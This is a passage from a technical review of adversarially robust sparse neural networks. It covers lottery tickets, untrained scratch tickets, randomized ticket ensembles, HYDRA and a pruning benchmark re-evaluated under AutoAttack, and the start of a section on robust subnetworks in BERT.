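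The proof assumes a fully connected network with very wide layers of equal width, squared loss, and outputs that change smoothly with the image. It does not require pixels to stay between 0 and 1. The learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/T, so the theorem covers only a limited amount of training, regardless of the number of steps.

Shi and colleagues present the theorem as proof that adversarial winning tickets exist, but it shows only that a network with a small-α mask will follow the dense network, not that such a mask exists at any given sparsity. The bound can also be too loose to help. With labels of 0 and 1, it is informative only if it limits a typical output difference to below about 0.5. Even with a perfect mask (α = 0), that requires C to be below 2 when ε = 8/255, and below about 0.2 when ε = 0.3, the usual value for MNIST.

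#### How well it works

The table compares these tickets with those of Cosentino and colleagues on MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers. The dense network had 98.96% clean and 91.1% robust accuracy.

| Sparsity | Cosentino and colleagues, clean / robust | Shi and colleagues, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 48.7% | 98.07 / 60.14 | 99.13 / 91.21 |
| 83.1% | 97.73 / 59.91 | 96.58 / 89.30 |
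| 91.3% | 97.20 / 57.60 | 94.48 / 87.51 |
| 96.4% | 95.58 / 48.81 | 91.74 / 83.60 |
| 98.2% | 92.67 / 38.23 | 87.69 / 78.66 |

The new tickets were far more robust at every sparsity level, but from 83.1% upward they were less accurate on clean images. They matched the dense network only at 48.7% sparsity, which is low for a winning ticket. A convolutional network did better, with about 98% clean and 96% robust accuracy at 97% sparsity. The choice of mask mattered there, since a ticket that kept 1% of the weights was more robust than a random mask that kept 3%.

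Kernels take a lot of computation, so Shi and colleagues used only the diagonal entries for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Their tickets had 46.68% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity and 45.87% at 95%. They list the VGG-16 tickets of Wang and colleagues at 40.10% and 45.15%, but Wang and colleagues' own table has those two numbers the other way around. With the order corrected, Shi and colleagues' tickets lead by 1.5 points at 90% sparsity instead of 6.6, and by 5.8 points at 95% instead of 0.7. Part of that lead could come from the training schedule. Shi and colleagues trained for 20 epochs after finding the mask, while Wang and colleagues trained for 240 in total, and the longer schedule leaves more time for robust overfitting.

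## Do untrained networks contain subnetworks that resist attack?

Large random networks contain untrained subnetworks that resist attack nearly as well as adversarially trained networks. Finding one takes about as much computation as adversarial training, because the search must adjust the mask on attacked images. Reported gains in robustness are much larger for defenses that switch at random among several of these subnetworks. But the tests used attacks that tend to overstate the robustness of such systems, so the true gains are probably smaller. The main experiments date from 2021 and 2022.

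### Learning a mask under attack

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, filled a network with random weights θ and froze them. They then gave every weight a score s and looked for the scores that would make the network robust:

min over s of the sum over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(m(s)⊙θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, except that the outer minimization changes the scores instead of the weights. In each layer, the mask m(s) keeps the same fixed share of weights, those with the highest scores. For each batch of CIFAR images, the search works as follows:

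1. Build the mask from the current scores.
2. Attack the masked network with seven steps of PGD.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images and update all the scores, including those of removed weights.

As in edge-popup, the last step passes each mask entry's gradient straight through to its score.

The paper's phrase "without any model training" refers only to the weights. The search ran for 160 epochs on the labeled training images, and each batch needed eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the scores. Adversarially training the weights with the same attack would take eight per batch too. The results support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that robustness doesn't require adversarial training of the weights, but the mask still had to be trained on attacked images.

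### How robust are the tickets?

The table compares two of these robust scratch tickets with the adversarially trained dense versions of the same networks, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. PGD ran for 20 steps.

| Network | Sparsity | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, dense | 0% | 81.73% | 50.19% | 46.39% |
| ResNet-18, ticket | 80% | 79.30% | 48.11% | 42.55% |
| WideResNet-32, dense | 0% | 85.93% | 52.27% | 49.66% |
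| WideResNet-32, ticket | 90% | 83.45% | 51.39% | 43.91% |

Under PGD, both tickets come close to their dense networks, trailing by 2.1 points for ResNet-18 and 0.9 for WideResNet-32, but neither is within the half-point margin that Ma and colleagues allowed for clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the gaps grow to 3.8 and 5.8 points. The 5.8-point gap may be an error, because the same WideResNet ticket scored almost as well at ε = 12/255 (43.67%) as at 8/255, and a ticket with half as many weights scored 48.90% at 8/255.

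Fu and colleagues compare their untrained ticket, which scored 51.39%, with an adversarially trained ticket from Li and colleagues, which scored 50.48% at 80% sparsity. The untrained ticket was slightly more robust and kept half as large a share of its weights. But the dense networks in the two studies differed by more than the tickets did (52.27% for Fu and colleagues, 50.07% for Li and colleagues), and only the trained ticket matched its dense network. The comparison shows that untrained tickets are competitive, but it is not evidence that leaving the weights untrained is an advantage.

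The ImageNet tests compared tickets from larger random networks with an adversarially trained dense ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million weights. A ResNet-101 ticket with 10.6 million weights had 60.56% clean and 40.65% robust accuracy at ε = 2/255, compared with 56.25% and 37.09% for the ResNet-18. At ε = 4/255, the ticket's lead in robust accuracy was 1.2 points, down from 3.6. A ResNet-50 ticket with 9.4 million weights did worse than the ResNet-18 on every measure. The untrained approach seems to need a much larger random network to search, and these results don't show whether a ticket can match a dense ResNet-101.

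The tickets also resisted attacks that limit the total size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. With a limit of 2.0, a WideResNet-32 ticket at 95% sparsity had 45.96% accuracy, compared with 34.66% for the dense network. With a limit of 0.5, the ticket was only 2 percentage points more accurate. Both networks had learned from per-pixel attacks, so the dense one may have adapted too closely to that kind of attack.

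#### Which random networks work?

The search worked best when it kept between 5% and 40% of the weights. Keeping nearly all of them leaves a random network that performs near chance, and keeping very few leaves too few connections for the network to perform well. Removing whole rows or kernels also produced robust tickets, though performance dropped more. Removing whole channels failed, which limits the speed gains on ordinary hardware.

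Fu and colleagues tried four ways of drawing the random weights. All four produced robust tickets, but giving every weight in a layer the same absolute value and a random sign consistently worked best on both clean and attacked images. The weights in each layer of such a network differ only in sign, so the robustness must come from which connections survive and what signs they have.

They also ran the search on trained networks. Adversarially trained weights produced the most robust subnetworks, so random weights are not the best starting point for someone who can run both adversarial training and the search. Ordinarily trained weights produced less robust subnetworks than random ones, possibly because ordinary training had made the network sensitive to noise. Adding random noise to an image changed this network's internal features much more than those of the adversarially trained network.

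#### What does training the weights add?

Adversarially fine-tuning the surviving weights usually improved robust accuracy, with changes ranging from −0.2 to +3.5 points at sparsities from 80% to 99%. Fu and colleagues also kept the mask but drew new random weights and trained those. At sparsities from 80% to 95%, the resulting networks did no better than the untrained ticket, and sometimes did worse.

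The original random weights therefore matter here, unlike in Kim's clean-trained tickets, where new initial weights made almost no difference. That makes sense because this search picks connections for their exact weights. At 99% sparsity in WideResNet-32, however, training new weights worked better than leaving the original ones untouched.

### Switching among tickets at random

Fu and colleagues noticed that an attack made for one ticket often failed on a ticket of different sparsity from the same random network. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Dynamic Stochastic Ensemble with Adversarial Robust Lottery Ticket Subnetworks*. Their ResNet-18 tickets classified about 46% of images correctly when attacked directly, but 65.5% to 69.9% when the attack was made for another ResNet-18 ticket. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 66.5% to 73.6%, when the attack was made for a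 ResNet-34 ticket.

Sharing a random network doesn't seem to make tickets especially vulnerable to attacks made for one another. Fu and colleagues' tickets had 60% to 67% accuracy under attacks made for an adversarially trained dense ResNet-18, about the same as under attacks made for other tickets.

The Random RST Switch (R2S) defense stores six tickets with sparsities from 70% to 95% and picks one at random for each prediction. This takes little extra storage because the tickets share one set of random weights and differ only in their masks. The same random network can also serve several tasks. At 95% sparsity, a CIFAR-100 ticket from a random network was 1.7 points more robust than one from a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10.

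#### What does the attacker know?

In the main test, the attacker knows all six tickets but picks one at random and attacks only that one. The defender independently picks a ticket from the same set, so the two choices match one time in six. Accuracy is about 47% when they match and 67% otherwise, so the expected score is (47 + 5 × 67) / 6, or about 64%. R2S scored 63.93% with ResNet-18, which suggests that the result mostly measures how often the attacker picks the wrong ticket.

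A better attacker would look for one change that fools as many of the six tickets as possible. Fu and colleagues tried two such adaptive attacks, one that follows the average of the tickets' gradients and one that attacks their averaged prediction. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For the dense networks, all three PGD rows show ordinary PGD.

| Attack | ResNet-18, dense | ResNet-18, R2S | WideResNet-32, dense | WideResNet-32, R2S |
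|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.73% | 77.49% | 85.93% | 81.87% |
| PGD on one random ticket | 50.19% | 63.93% | 52.27% | 67.55% |
| PGD with averaged gradients | 50.19% | 57.59% | 52.27% | 64.98% |
| PGD on the averaged prediction | 50.19% | 59.05% | 52.27% | 62.10% |
| AutoAttack | 46.39% | 51.92% | 49.66% | 56.06% |

The adaptive attacks reduced R2S's apparent robustness by 5 to 6 points, but R2S was still at least 7 points more accurate than the dense networks under PGD. Its clean accuracy was about 4 points lower than theirs.

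#### Why averaged gradients can mislead

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that PGD with averaged gradients can miss a successful attack. For example, two linear classifiers with opposite weights, w and −w, may both label an image correctly with equal confidence. Their gradients then cancel, so PGD doesn't move the image, even though moving it far enough along w would fool one of the classifiers. A defender who chooses between them at random would then be wrong half the time.

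Their alternative, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time. For each, it computes a change that should fool that classifier, combines it with the change found so far, and keeps the result if the expected accuracy doesn't rise. They proved that for linear classifiers, ARC finds a successful attack if every classifier is initially correct and some allowed change fools at least one of them.

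The measured robustness of a randomized defense can depend heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10, a defense that randomly chose between two ResNet-20s had 61.10% robust accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients but 40.71% under ARC. A single adversarially trained ResNet-20 had 45.66% under ordinary PGD, so the randomized defense was less robust than the network it was supposed to improve on.

That pair was unusually fragile because one of its networks had no robustness to attacks aimed at it. Each scratch ticket is fairly robust by itself, so ARC would probably do less damage to R2S. In a fairer comparison, Dbouk and Shanbhag switched among eight ResNet-20s, each adversarially trained independently, and found that ARC was only slightly stronger than averaged-gradient PGD. But switching among these networks gained less than 3 points over a single network, under attacks limited by total size.

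AutoAttack isn't a reliable substitute for an attack designed around a model's randomness. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a randomized ensemble that had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. Their networks had an added front end that hid useful gradients, so an adaptive attack may not lower R2S's accuracy as much. RobustBench, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, doesn't accept randomized models.

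#### When can switching help?

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when switching between two networks improves robustness. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each network. Let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but no single change fools both. If the defender chooses each network half the time, the error under the best possible attack is:

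e = (e₁ + e₂ − P) / 2

Switching has a lower error than the better network only if P is greater than |e₁ − e₂|. For two tickets with 48% robust accuracy each, switching would reach 58% only if P were 20%, meaning that on one image in five the attacker could fool either ticket separately but not both at once.

P depends on whether *any* allowed change fools both tickets, including changes designed to do so. A transfer test only checks whether a change designed for one ticket also fools another, so poor transfer doesn't establish that P is large.

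Six equally vulnerable tickets could in principle have one-sixth the error of a single ticket, so the theory doesn't rule out the R2S results. In practice, Dbouk and Shanbhag gained much less. Switching among four adversarially trained ResNet-18s raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.72% to 51.43% under ARC, and training the networks specifically for switching raised it to 52.13%.

These are the closest available comparisons, although none of the networks was a ticket. If switching adds about 3 points to ResNet-18 tickets that start about 2 points behind their dense network, R2S would be only slightly more robust than the dense network and less accurate on clean images. Running ARC on the six tickets would settle the question.

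#### Mixing architectures

Peng and colleagues expanded the idea to 40 tickets, with ten sparsities for each of four architectures. Their defense chooses some architectures at random, then one or two tickets from each, and adds the tickets' outputs. There are nearly ten million possible combinations.

The attacker knew which architectures and sparsities were in the collection and used PGD with averaged gradients. The defense had 87.01% clean and 67.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the same comparison, R2S had 57.6% robust accuracy with ResNet-18 and 64.7% with WideResNet-32.

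Part of the improvement must come from ordinary ensembling. The best single ticket had 83.1% clean accuracy, almost 4 points below the combination, and choosing one ticket at random could not have closed that gap. Comparing the combination with a fixed ensemble of the same size would show how much the randomness adds. The robustness figure has the same weakness as the R2S results, because averaged gradients can miss attacks that work on particular combinations.

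### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later figures for scratch tickets are much lower but hard to interpret. Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, list a ResNet-18 ticket at 80% sparsity with 61.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 41.01% under PGD and 18.38% under AutoAttack. Fu and colleagues reported 42.55% under AutoAttack at the same sparsity. Jung and Song's clean accuracy was also 18 points lower, so their search probably used different settings or went badly.

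Other entries in that comparison look doubtful too. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, Jung and Song list the same clean accuracy, 82.39%, for the ResNet-18 and VGG-16 scratch tickets. They also give the VGG-16 ticket a higher score under AutoAttack (45.52%) than under PGD (41.94%), although AutoAttack is normally the stronger test. These results are weak evidence that the original tickets were less robust than reported.

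Recent research on strong tickets has focused on finding them more reliably. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) found that edge-popup depends heavily on the share of weights it keeps in each layer. Clean accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% across different choices of these shares for a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. Their method adds a second set of scores to each layer, which compete with the real weights' scores for places in the mask, so the search determines how many real weights each layer keeps.

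At an actual sparsity of 90%, the new method reached 78.0% accuracy and ordinary edge-popup reached 77.7%, so the new method's main advantage is that it needs less tuning. The main experiments measured only clean accuracy. Fu and colleagues kept the same share of weights in every layer, so their tickets may not be the most robust in their random networks.

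## How robust are sparse networks when all face the same strong attacks?

On CIFAR-10, the best sparse networks with 90% of their weights removed classify 44% to 46% of images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. That is one to three percentage points below the best dense networks of the same architectures. The drop from dense to sparse is much larger on ImageNet. Earlier papers reported higher robustness for several of the same pruning methods, partly because they used weaker attacks. But dense networks lose about as much accuracy as sparse ones when the attack gets stronger, so weak attacks mainly distorted comparisons between papers.

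### One method, three robust accuracies

The robust accuracy reported for HYDRA, a method for pruning adversarially trained networks, varies with the attack and the training data. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported 48.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a VGG16 at 95% sparsity under 50 steps of PGD, and 44.8% under AutoAttack. They had trained with 500,000 extra images. When Piras et al. (2025) ran HYDRA on the standard training images alone, the VGG16 had 42.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

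All three figures are for the same method, architecture, sparsity and ε. About four of the six points between the highest and the lowest come from the difference in attack, and about two from the difference in training.

The low figure comes from the journal version of *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), a survey and benchmark of 26 methods. Only nine were tested against AutoAttack in their original papers, although most of the methods appeared after it was available. The other 17 were tested mainly against PGD, and three evaluations used fewer than ten steps.

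### How HYDRA chooses weights

HYDRA starts from a dense network that has already had adversarial training, with final weights θ. It then looks for the mask that does least damage under attack:

min over m of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(m⊙θ, x + δ, y) ], with at most k ones in m

1. Give each weight a starting score proportional to the weight itself, scaled within its layer.
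2. Freeze the weights. For each batch, keep only the k weights whose scores have the largest absolute values, attack the resulting network, and update all the scores to lower the loss.
3. After 20 epochs, fix the mask.
4. Fine-tune the surviving weights with adversarial training for 100 epochs, starting from θ.

In practice, HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. Its search closely resembles the one for robust scratch tickets, except that it starts from trained weights.

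The next table compares ways of choosing the mask for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD. The dense network had 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% accuracy under PGD.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| Remove the smallest weights | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
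| HYDRA with random starting scores | 74.8 / 45.2 | 72.5 / 42.3 | 65.4 / 36.8 |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

With random starting scores, HYDRA did worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity. Its success therefore depends on starting from magnitude pruning and correcting it. The correction adds about two points of robust accuracy at 90% sparsity and almost eight at 99%.

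HYDRA keeps the trained values of the weights that survive pruning, whereas a lottery ticket with the same mask would reset them before retraining. HYDRA's results therefore show how well robustness survives pruning, not whether a sparse network could have learned it alone. Training one HYDRA mask with and without this reset would measure how much the reset reduces robustness.

The mask can also create robustness. Sehwag and colleagues started with a VGG16 trained only on clean images, which had 0% robust accuracy. They searched it for a mask without changing any weights and found a subnetwork at 50% sparsity with 43.5% robust accuracy.

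#### Robustness that no attack can lower

HYDRA reports certified accuracy for some of its networks. This is the share of images for which a calculation guarantees that no change within a set limit can produce a wrong answer, so it doesn't depend on the strength of any particular attack. With randomized smoothing, which gives a statistical guarantee, a dense WideResNet-28-4 had 63.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The pruned networks had 63.0% at 90% sparsity, 62.5% at 95% and 56.0% at 99%. However, the limit was equivalent to about 2/255 per pixel, a quarter of the usual 8/255.

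### Ten methods under AutoAttack

Piras et al. classify pruning methods by when they prune and how. The "how" covers whether a method removes single weights or whole filters, whether it removes the same share of every layer, and how it chooses which weights to remove. HYDRA, for instance, prunes after training, removes an equal share of each layer, and chooses weights by learned scores. Flying Bird changes its mask during training and lets the share vary between layers.

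The benchmark covered 11 pruning methods with usable code. Ten could remove single weights and four could remove filters. Each pruned ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, to 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity for single weights and 50%, 75% and 90% for filters. The resulting 168 networks all faced AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on the full test set.

RADMM, from Ye and colleagues, and Robust Bird and Flying Bird, from Chen and colleagues, were mentioned earlier. HARP learns scores as HYDRA does, but also learns how much to remove from each layer. PwoA trains the sparse network to imitate a robust dense one. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, first on clean images and then under AutoAttack, for networks pruned by removing single weights.

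| Method | ResNet-18, 90% | ResNet-18, 95% | ResNet-18, 99% | VGG16, 90% | VGG16, 95% | VGG16, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying Bird | 80.7 / 46.5 | 77.4 / 46.1 | 75.4 / 42.0 | 76.7 / 44.0 | 75.2 / 44.5 | 72.5 / 40.5 |
| HARP | 83.4 / 45.4 | 83.4 / 45.7 | 83.1 / 45.5 | 80.7 / 42.8 | 80.3 / 41.2 | 79.4 / 42.0 |
| PwoA | 83.3 / 45.4 | 82.6 / 41.3 | 76.3 / 29.0 | 67.5 / 30.5 | 65.9 / 26.4 | 58.4 / 15.4 |
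| RADMM | 80.5 / 43.7 | 79.3 / 42.6 | 71.2 / 37.2 | 74.8 / 39.9 | 72.7 / 38.4 | 57.7 / 31.3 |
| Robust Bird | 78.2 / 43.4 | 79.3 / 44.6 | 69.4 / 37.1 | 74.0 / 41.6 | 76.2 / 41.8 | 67.9 / 37.5 |
| HYDRA | 76.7 / 43.3 | 76.2 / 42.5 | 72.2 / 38.8 | 78.3 / 43.8 | 76.6 / 42.6 | 70.6 / 35.6 |
| TwinRep | 76.4 / 42.9 | 73.2 / 41.5 | 65.0 / 36.1 | 75.4 / 41.8 | 74.2 / 40.8 | 70.0 / 38.5 |
| Li and colleagues' tickets | 77.4 / 41.3 | 73.5 / 39.3 | 59.4 / 31.4 | 75.7 / 39.3 | 69.3 / 38.3 | 58.5 / 31.2 |
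| MAD | 73.7 / 41.1 | 70.7 / 39.0 | 58.9 / 29.3 | 72.1 / 39.8 | 70.5 / 38.1 | 43.4 / 25.9 |
| Robust scratch tickets | 60.9 / 14.3 | 56.9 / 16.8 | 48.9 / 15.2 | 75.8 / 27.0 | 71.5 / 23.9 | 64.2 / 14.8 |

At 90% sparsity, HYDRA's VGG16 matched its dense network's 78.1% accuracy on clean images and exceeded its 42.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack by a point. HYDRA's sparse ResNet-18 was less accurate than its dense network, by 2.5 points on clean images and 3.6 under attack.

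Testing only on clean images can miss a loss of robustness. At 99% sparsity, HARP's ResNet-18 was 1.8 points more accurate than its dense network on clean images but 4.0 points less accurate under attack.

Li and colleagues' tickets, which restart from their initial weights, scored 2.0 points below HYDRA on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity and 7.4 points below it at 99%. This fits the idea that resetting the weights reduces robustness, but Robust Bird, which also finds its mask early and then trains, did about as well as HYDRA at 90% and better at 95%. The methods differ in too many other ways for these comparisons to isolate the effect of resetting.

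The scratch-ticket figures probably reflect a failed reproduction. Fu and colleagues reported 42.55% for ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity. Piras et al. say they had trouble matching the published results for scratch tickets and MAD, and they invite the original researchers to send their trained networks.

Removing filters usually reduced robustness more than removing single weights. At 90% sparsity, RADMM's ResNet-18 had 37.3% robust accuracy with filters removed, compared with 43.7% with single weights removed. TwinRep was the exception, at 44.3% with filters removed and 42.9% with single weights removed. This is encouraging because removing filters can speed up a network on ordinary hardware.

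The ranking also depends on ε. Piras et al. used a second attack that searches for the smallest change that fools each network, so it gives accuracy at every ε at once. Among HARP, Flying Bird and HYDRA, HARP was the most robust to small changes and HYDRA to large ones. Flying Bird typically ranked first only in a narrow range around ε = 8/255, the value almost everyone reports.

### How far did earlier figures fall?

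Piras et al. compared their AutoAttack results with PGD figures from the original papers. These are the ResNet-18 results for single weights:

| Method | Sparsity | Original, PGD | Re-evaluation, AutoAttack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep | 90% | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 |
| TwinRep | 95% | 47.10% | 41.47% | 5.63 |
| Robust Bird | 90% | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 |
| Robust Bird | 95% | 47.53% | 44.60% | 2.93 |
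| Flying Bird | 90% | 50.97% | 46.49% | 4.48 |
| Flying Bird | 95% | 49.62% | 46.10% | 3.52 |
| RADMM | 93.75%, then 90% | 47.00% | 43.68% | 3.32 |

Across all 17 comparisons, including those with VGG16 and filter pruning, the drops ranged from 1.7 to 6.4 points and averaged 3.9. Piras et al. conclude that the original papers overestimated robustness. But Piras et al. pruned and trained the networks again themselves, so differences in training also contributed to the drops.

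A fall of 3.9 points is also normal for a dense network. Accuracy was 3.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD for the dense VGG16 in the HYDRA experiments, and 3.8 points lower for Fu and colleagues' dense ResNet-18. A paper that tested its sparse and dense networks with the same PGD attack may therefore have got the difference between them about right, even though both accuracies were too high.

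### Dividing the weights among the layers

Flying Bird and HARP were the only methods to stay above 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10. Both adjust how many weights each layer keeps, and Piras et al. suspect that this explains their lead.

A simple baseline supports these findings. It removes the smallest weights, first in equal shares from every layer and then in shares set by LAMP, a formula that calculates each layer's share from its weights with no extra computation. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy.

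| Network and layer shares | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, equal | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| ResNet-18, LAMP | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| VGG16, equal | 35.54% | 32.47% | 27.52% |
| VGG16, LAMP | 40.12% | 37.81% | 33.07% |

Changing only the layer shares added between 2.4 and 6.9 points. With LAMP, magnitude pruning beat five of the ten specialized methods on VGG16 at 90% sparsity, and five on each network at 99%. Piras et al. found that developers rarely compare their methods with such a simple baseline. The best specialized methods justify their complexity, since HARP's ResNet-18 was 8.5 points ahead of LAMP's at 99%.

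### The same attack after different training

Developers can submit new methods to the benchmark by testing their networks with its code and sending in the results. The maintainers evaluate each submission before updating the leaderboard. But using the same attack doesn't make results from separate papers comparable. *S2AP*, from October 2025, reran HARP and HYDRA with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. At 90% sparsity, HARP's ResNet-18 had 49.5% robust accuracy, compared with 45.4% in the benchmark, and HYDRA's had 46.8%, compared with 43.3%. Training is the most likely cause of these differences, since *S2AP* used one robust loss, TRADES, at every stage.

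Those differences are larger than the improvements from *S2AP* in its main CIFAR-10 comparison, which covers fine-tuned convolutional networks. Before each update, the method shifts the scores in the direction that most raises the robust loss, so that the search settles on a mask that small changes in the scores won't change. The largest gain in that comparison is 1.3 points, although the paper gives the gain as up to two.

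Fine-tuning removed most of the differences in robust accuracy between masks. For VGG16 at 99% sparsity, HARP's mask gave 24.2% before fine-tuning, and the *S2AP* version gave 36.4%. After fine-tuning, the two networks had 41.4% and 42.0%.

Pruning reduced robust accuracy much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. HARP's ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 33.0% robust accuracy at 80% sparsity to 24.1% at 90% and 12.9% at 99%, while its ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost nothing between 80% and 90%. In 2020, Sehwag and colleagues had also found a large drop on ImageNet under PGD at 4/255, from 32.0% for the dense ResNet-50 to 21.4% at 95% sparsity. CIFAR-10 results are therefore a poor guide to how sparse a network can be on larger tasks without losing robustness.

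*S2AP* also includes what it calls the first adversarial pruning of a transformer. A small vision transformer pruned with HYDRA had 26.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20% sparsity and 24.7% at 50%, far less than the convolutional networks had at 90% sparsity. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) applies robust pruning to spiking networks, which communicate in brief pulses.

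Not every paper uses the common protocol. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) compares its method with HYDRA and Flying Bird+ using PGD attacks that limit the total size of the change to each image, to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so its figures can't be compared with the benchmark's.

### What can tests on handwritten digits establish?

In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) used small networks and simple images, which let them repeat experiments many times and average some results over 32 networks. Each network had three layers at 99% sparsity and a dense output layer. After every training epoch, they removed the weakest connections and added new ones, either at random or where a formula predicted a link. The images came from MNIST and three similar datasets, one each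 of clothing, Japanese characters and letters.

The experiments damage the network and don't alter the images, although the abstract lists an adversarial attack among the tests. Sulyok and colleagues removed connections, shuffled weights or added noise to them, with no retraining afterward. When they removed the strongest connections first, accuracy collapsed after a few percent were gone. When they removed the weakest first, networks with random regrowth lost little accuracy until about 80% were gone, which leaves 0.2% of all possible connections.

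These results show that a network at 99% sparsity can still have many expendable connections. They are not evidence about corrupted or adversarial images. Because they include no dense network for comparison, they don't show whether sparsity made the networks more or less fragile.

In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) adversarially trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, removed up to 80% of its weights and retrained it. Under 40 steps of PGD on the images at ε = 0.3, the dense network averaged 91.2% accuracy over five runs, and the pruned networks averaged between 89.6% and 92.3%. These differences are close to the variation between runs. They tested only FGSM and PGD attacks, and the pruned networks had an extra round of training.

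They also simulated faulty chips by setting surviving weights to zero. Adversarially trained networks broke down at lower fault rates than ordinary ones, so being robust to altered images did not make them robust to damaged weights. With 40% of the weights faulty, the unpruned network's clean accuracy averaged 70.4%, but the standard deviation was 31 points, so a single run would have been almost useless as an estimate.

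MNIST is an easy test of adversarial robustness because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. A network can undo much of a 0.3 change by, in effect, rounding each pixel to black or white, which is impossible with color photographs. A pruning method that fails on MNIST probably has a serious flaw, but one that succeeds there may still lose much of its robustness on ImageNet.

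## Do language models contain robust tickets?

BERT, an early language model with about 110 million weights, contains subnetworks that nearly match its accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and withstand word substitutions much better than the whole network. Some BERT subnetworks also rely less on shortcuts such as words shared between two sentences, but a full BERT trained to avoid the same shortcuts does about as well. The main BERT experiments date from 2022. Removing about 3% of the weights from chat models has made harmful answers harder to elicit, but it has also made the models somewhat less useful. Those pruned models are not winning tickets, because nobody retrained them.

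### How attacks on text work

Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so image attacks have a simple limit, ε. Words can't. Replacing "film" with "movie" in a review keeps its meaning, while replacing "good" with "bad" reverses it, and no single number separates the two changes. Attackers therefore follow rules that are meant to preserve meaning. The BERT experiments used three attacks:

- **TextFooler** finds the words that matter most to the prediction and replaces them with grammatical synonyms until the prediction changes.
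- **BERT-Attack** uses BERT itself to suggest replacements that fit the sentence.
- **TextBugger** misspells words as well as replacing them.

Accuracy under attack is the text version of robust accuracy. It equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. A model with 94.1% clean accuracy that is fooled by 91.7% of attacks has 7.8% accuracy under attack. As with images, a better attack could lower the figure. The figure can also be too low. Some substitutions change the meaning of the text, and a model that rightly changes its answer is counted as fooled.

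Adversarial training on real word substitutions is impractical because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Researchers instead attack the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. PGD can shift these numbers within a limit ε, just as it shifts pixels. The shifted vectors usually don't match any real word, so the attack used in training differs from those used in testing.

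### Robust tickets in BERT

Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, proposed that a pretrained language model contains subnetworks that, when trained alone from the pretrained weights, are about as accurate as the full model and more robust to attack. Their search has four steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the task.
2. Learn a mask over the fine-tuned weights for 20 epochs, while attacking the word vectors.
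3. Remove the weights that the mask is least likely to keep.
4. Return the surviving weights to their pretrained values and fine-tune them normally.

The last step involves no attacks, so any extra robustness has to come from the choice of weights.

#### The hard concrete mask

The functional lottery tickets of Zhang and colleagues used a smooth mask that comes close to zero and one but never reaches them. Zheng and colleagues used the hard concrete distribution, which does reach them. For each weight, the search draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes:

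s = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + log α) / β)

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The first line gives a value s between 0 and 1, which tends to be high if α is high. The temperature β controls how close s usually is to 0 or 1. The second line stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so any s below 1/12 becomes exactly 0 and any s above 11/12 becomes exactly 1. Training adjusts α, and step 3 removes the weights with the lowest α.

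The full objective combines the attack with a penalty on the number of weights kept:

min over m of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(m⊙θ, x + δ, y) ] + λR(m)

Here x stands for the word vectors, and R(m) is the average probability that a mask entry is not zero. A larger λ removes more weights. On one dataset, more than 90% of the mask entries ended up very close to 0 or 1, so the final cut changed little.

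#### Accuracy before and after attack

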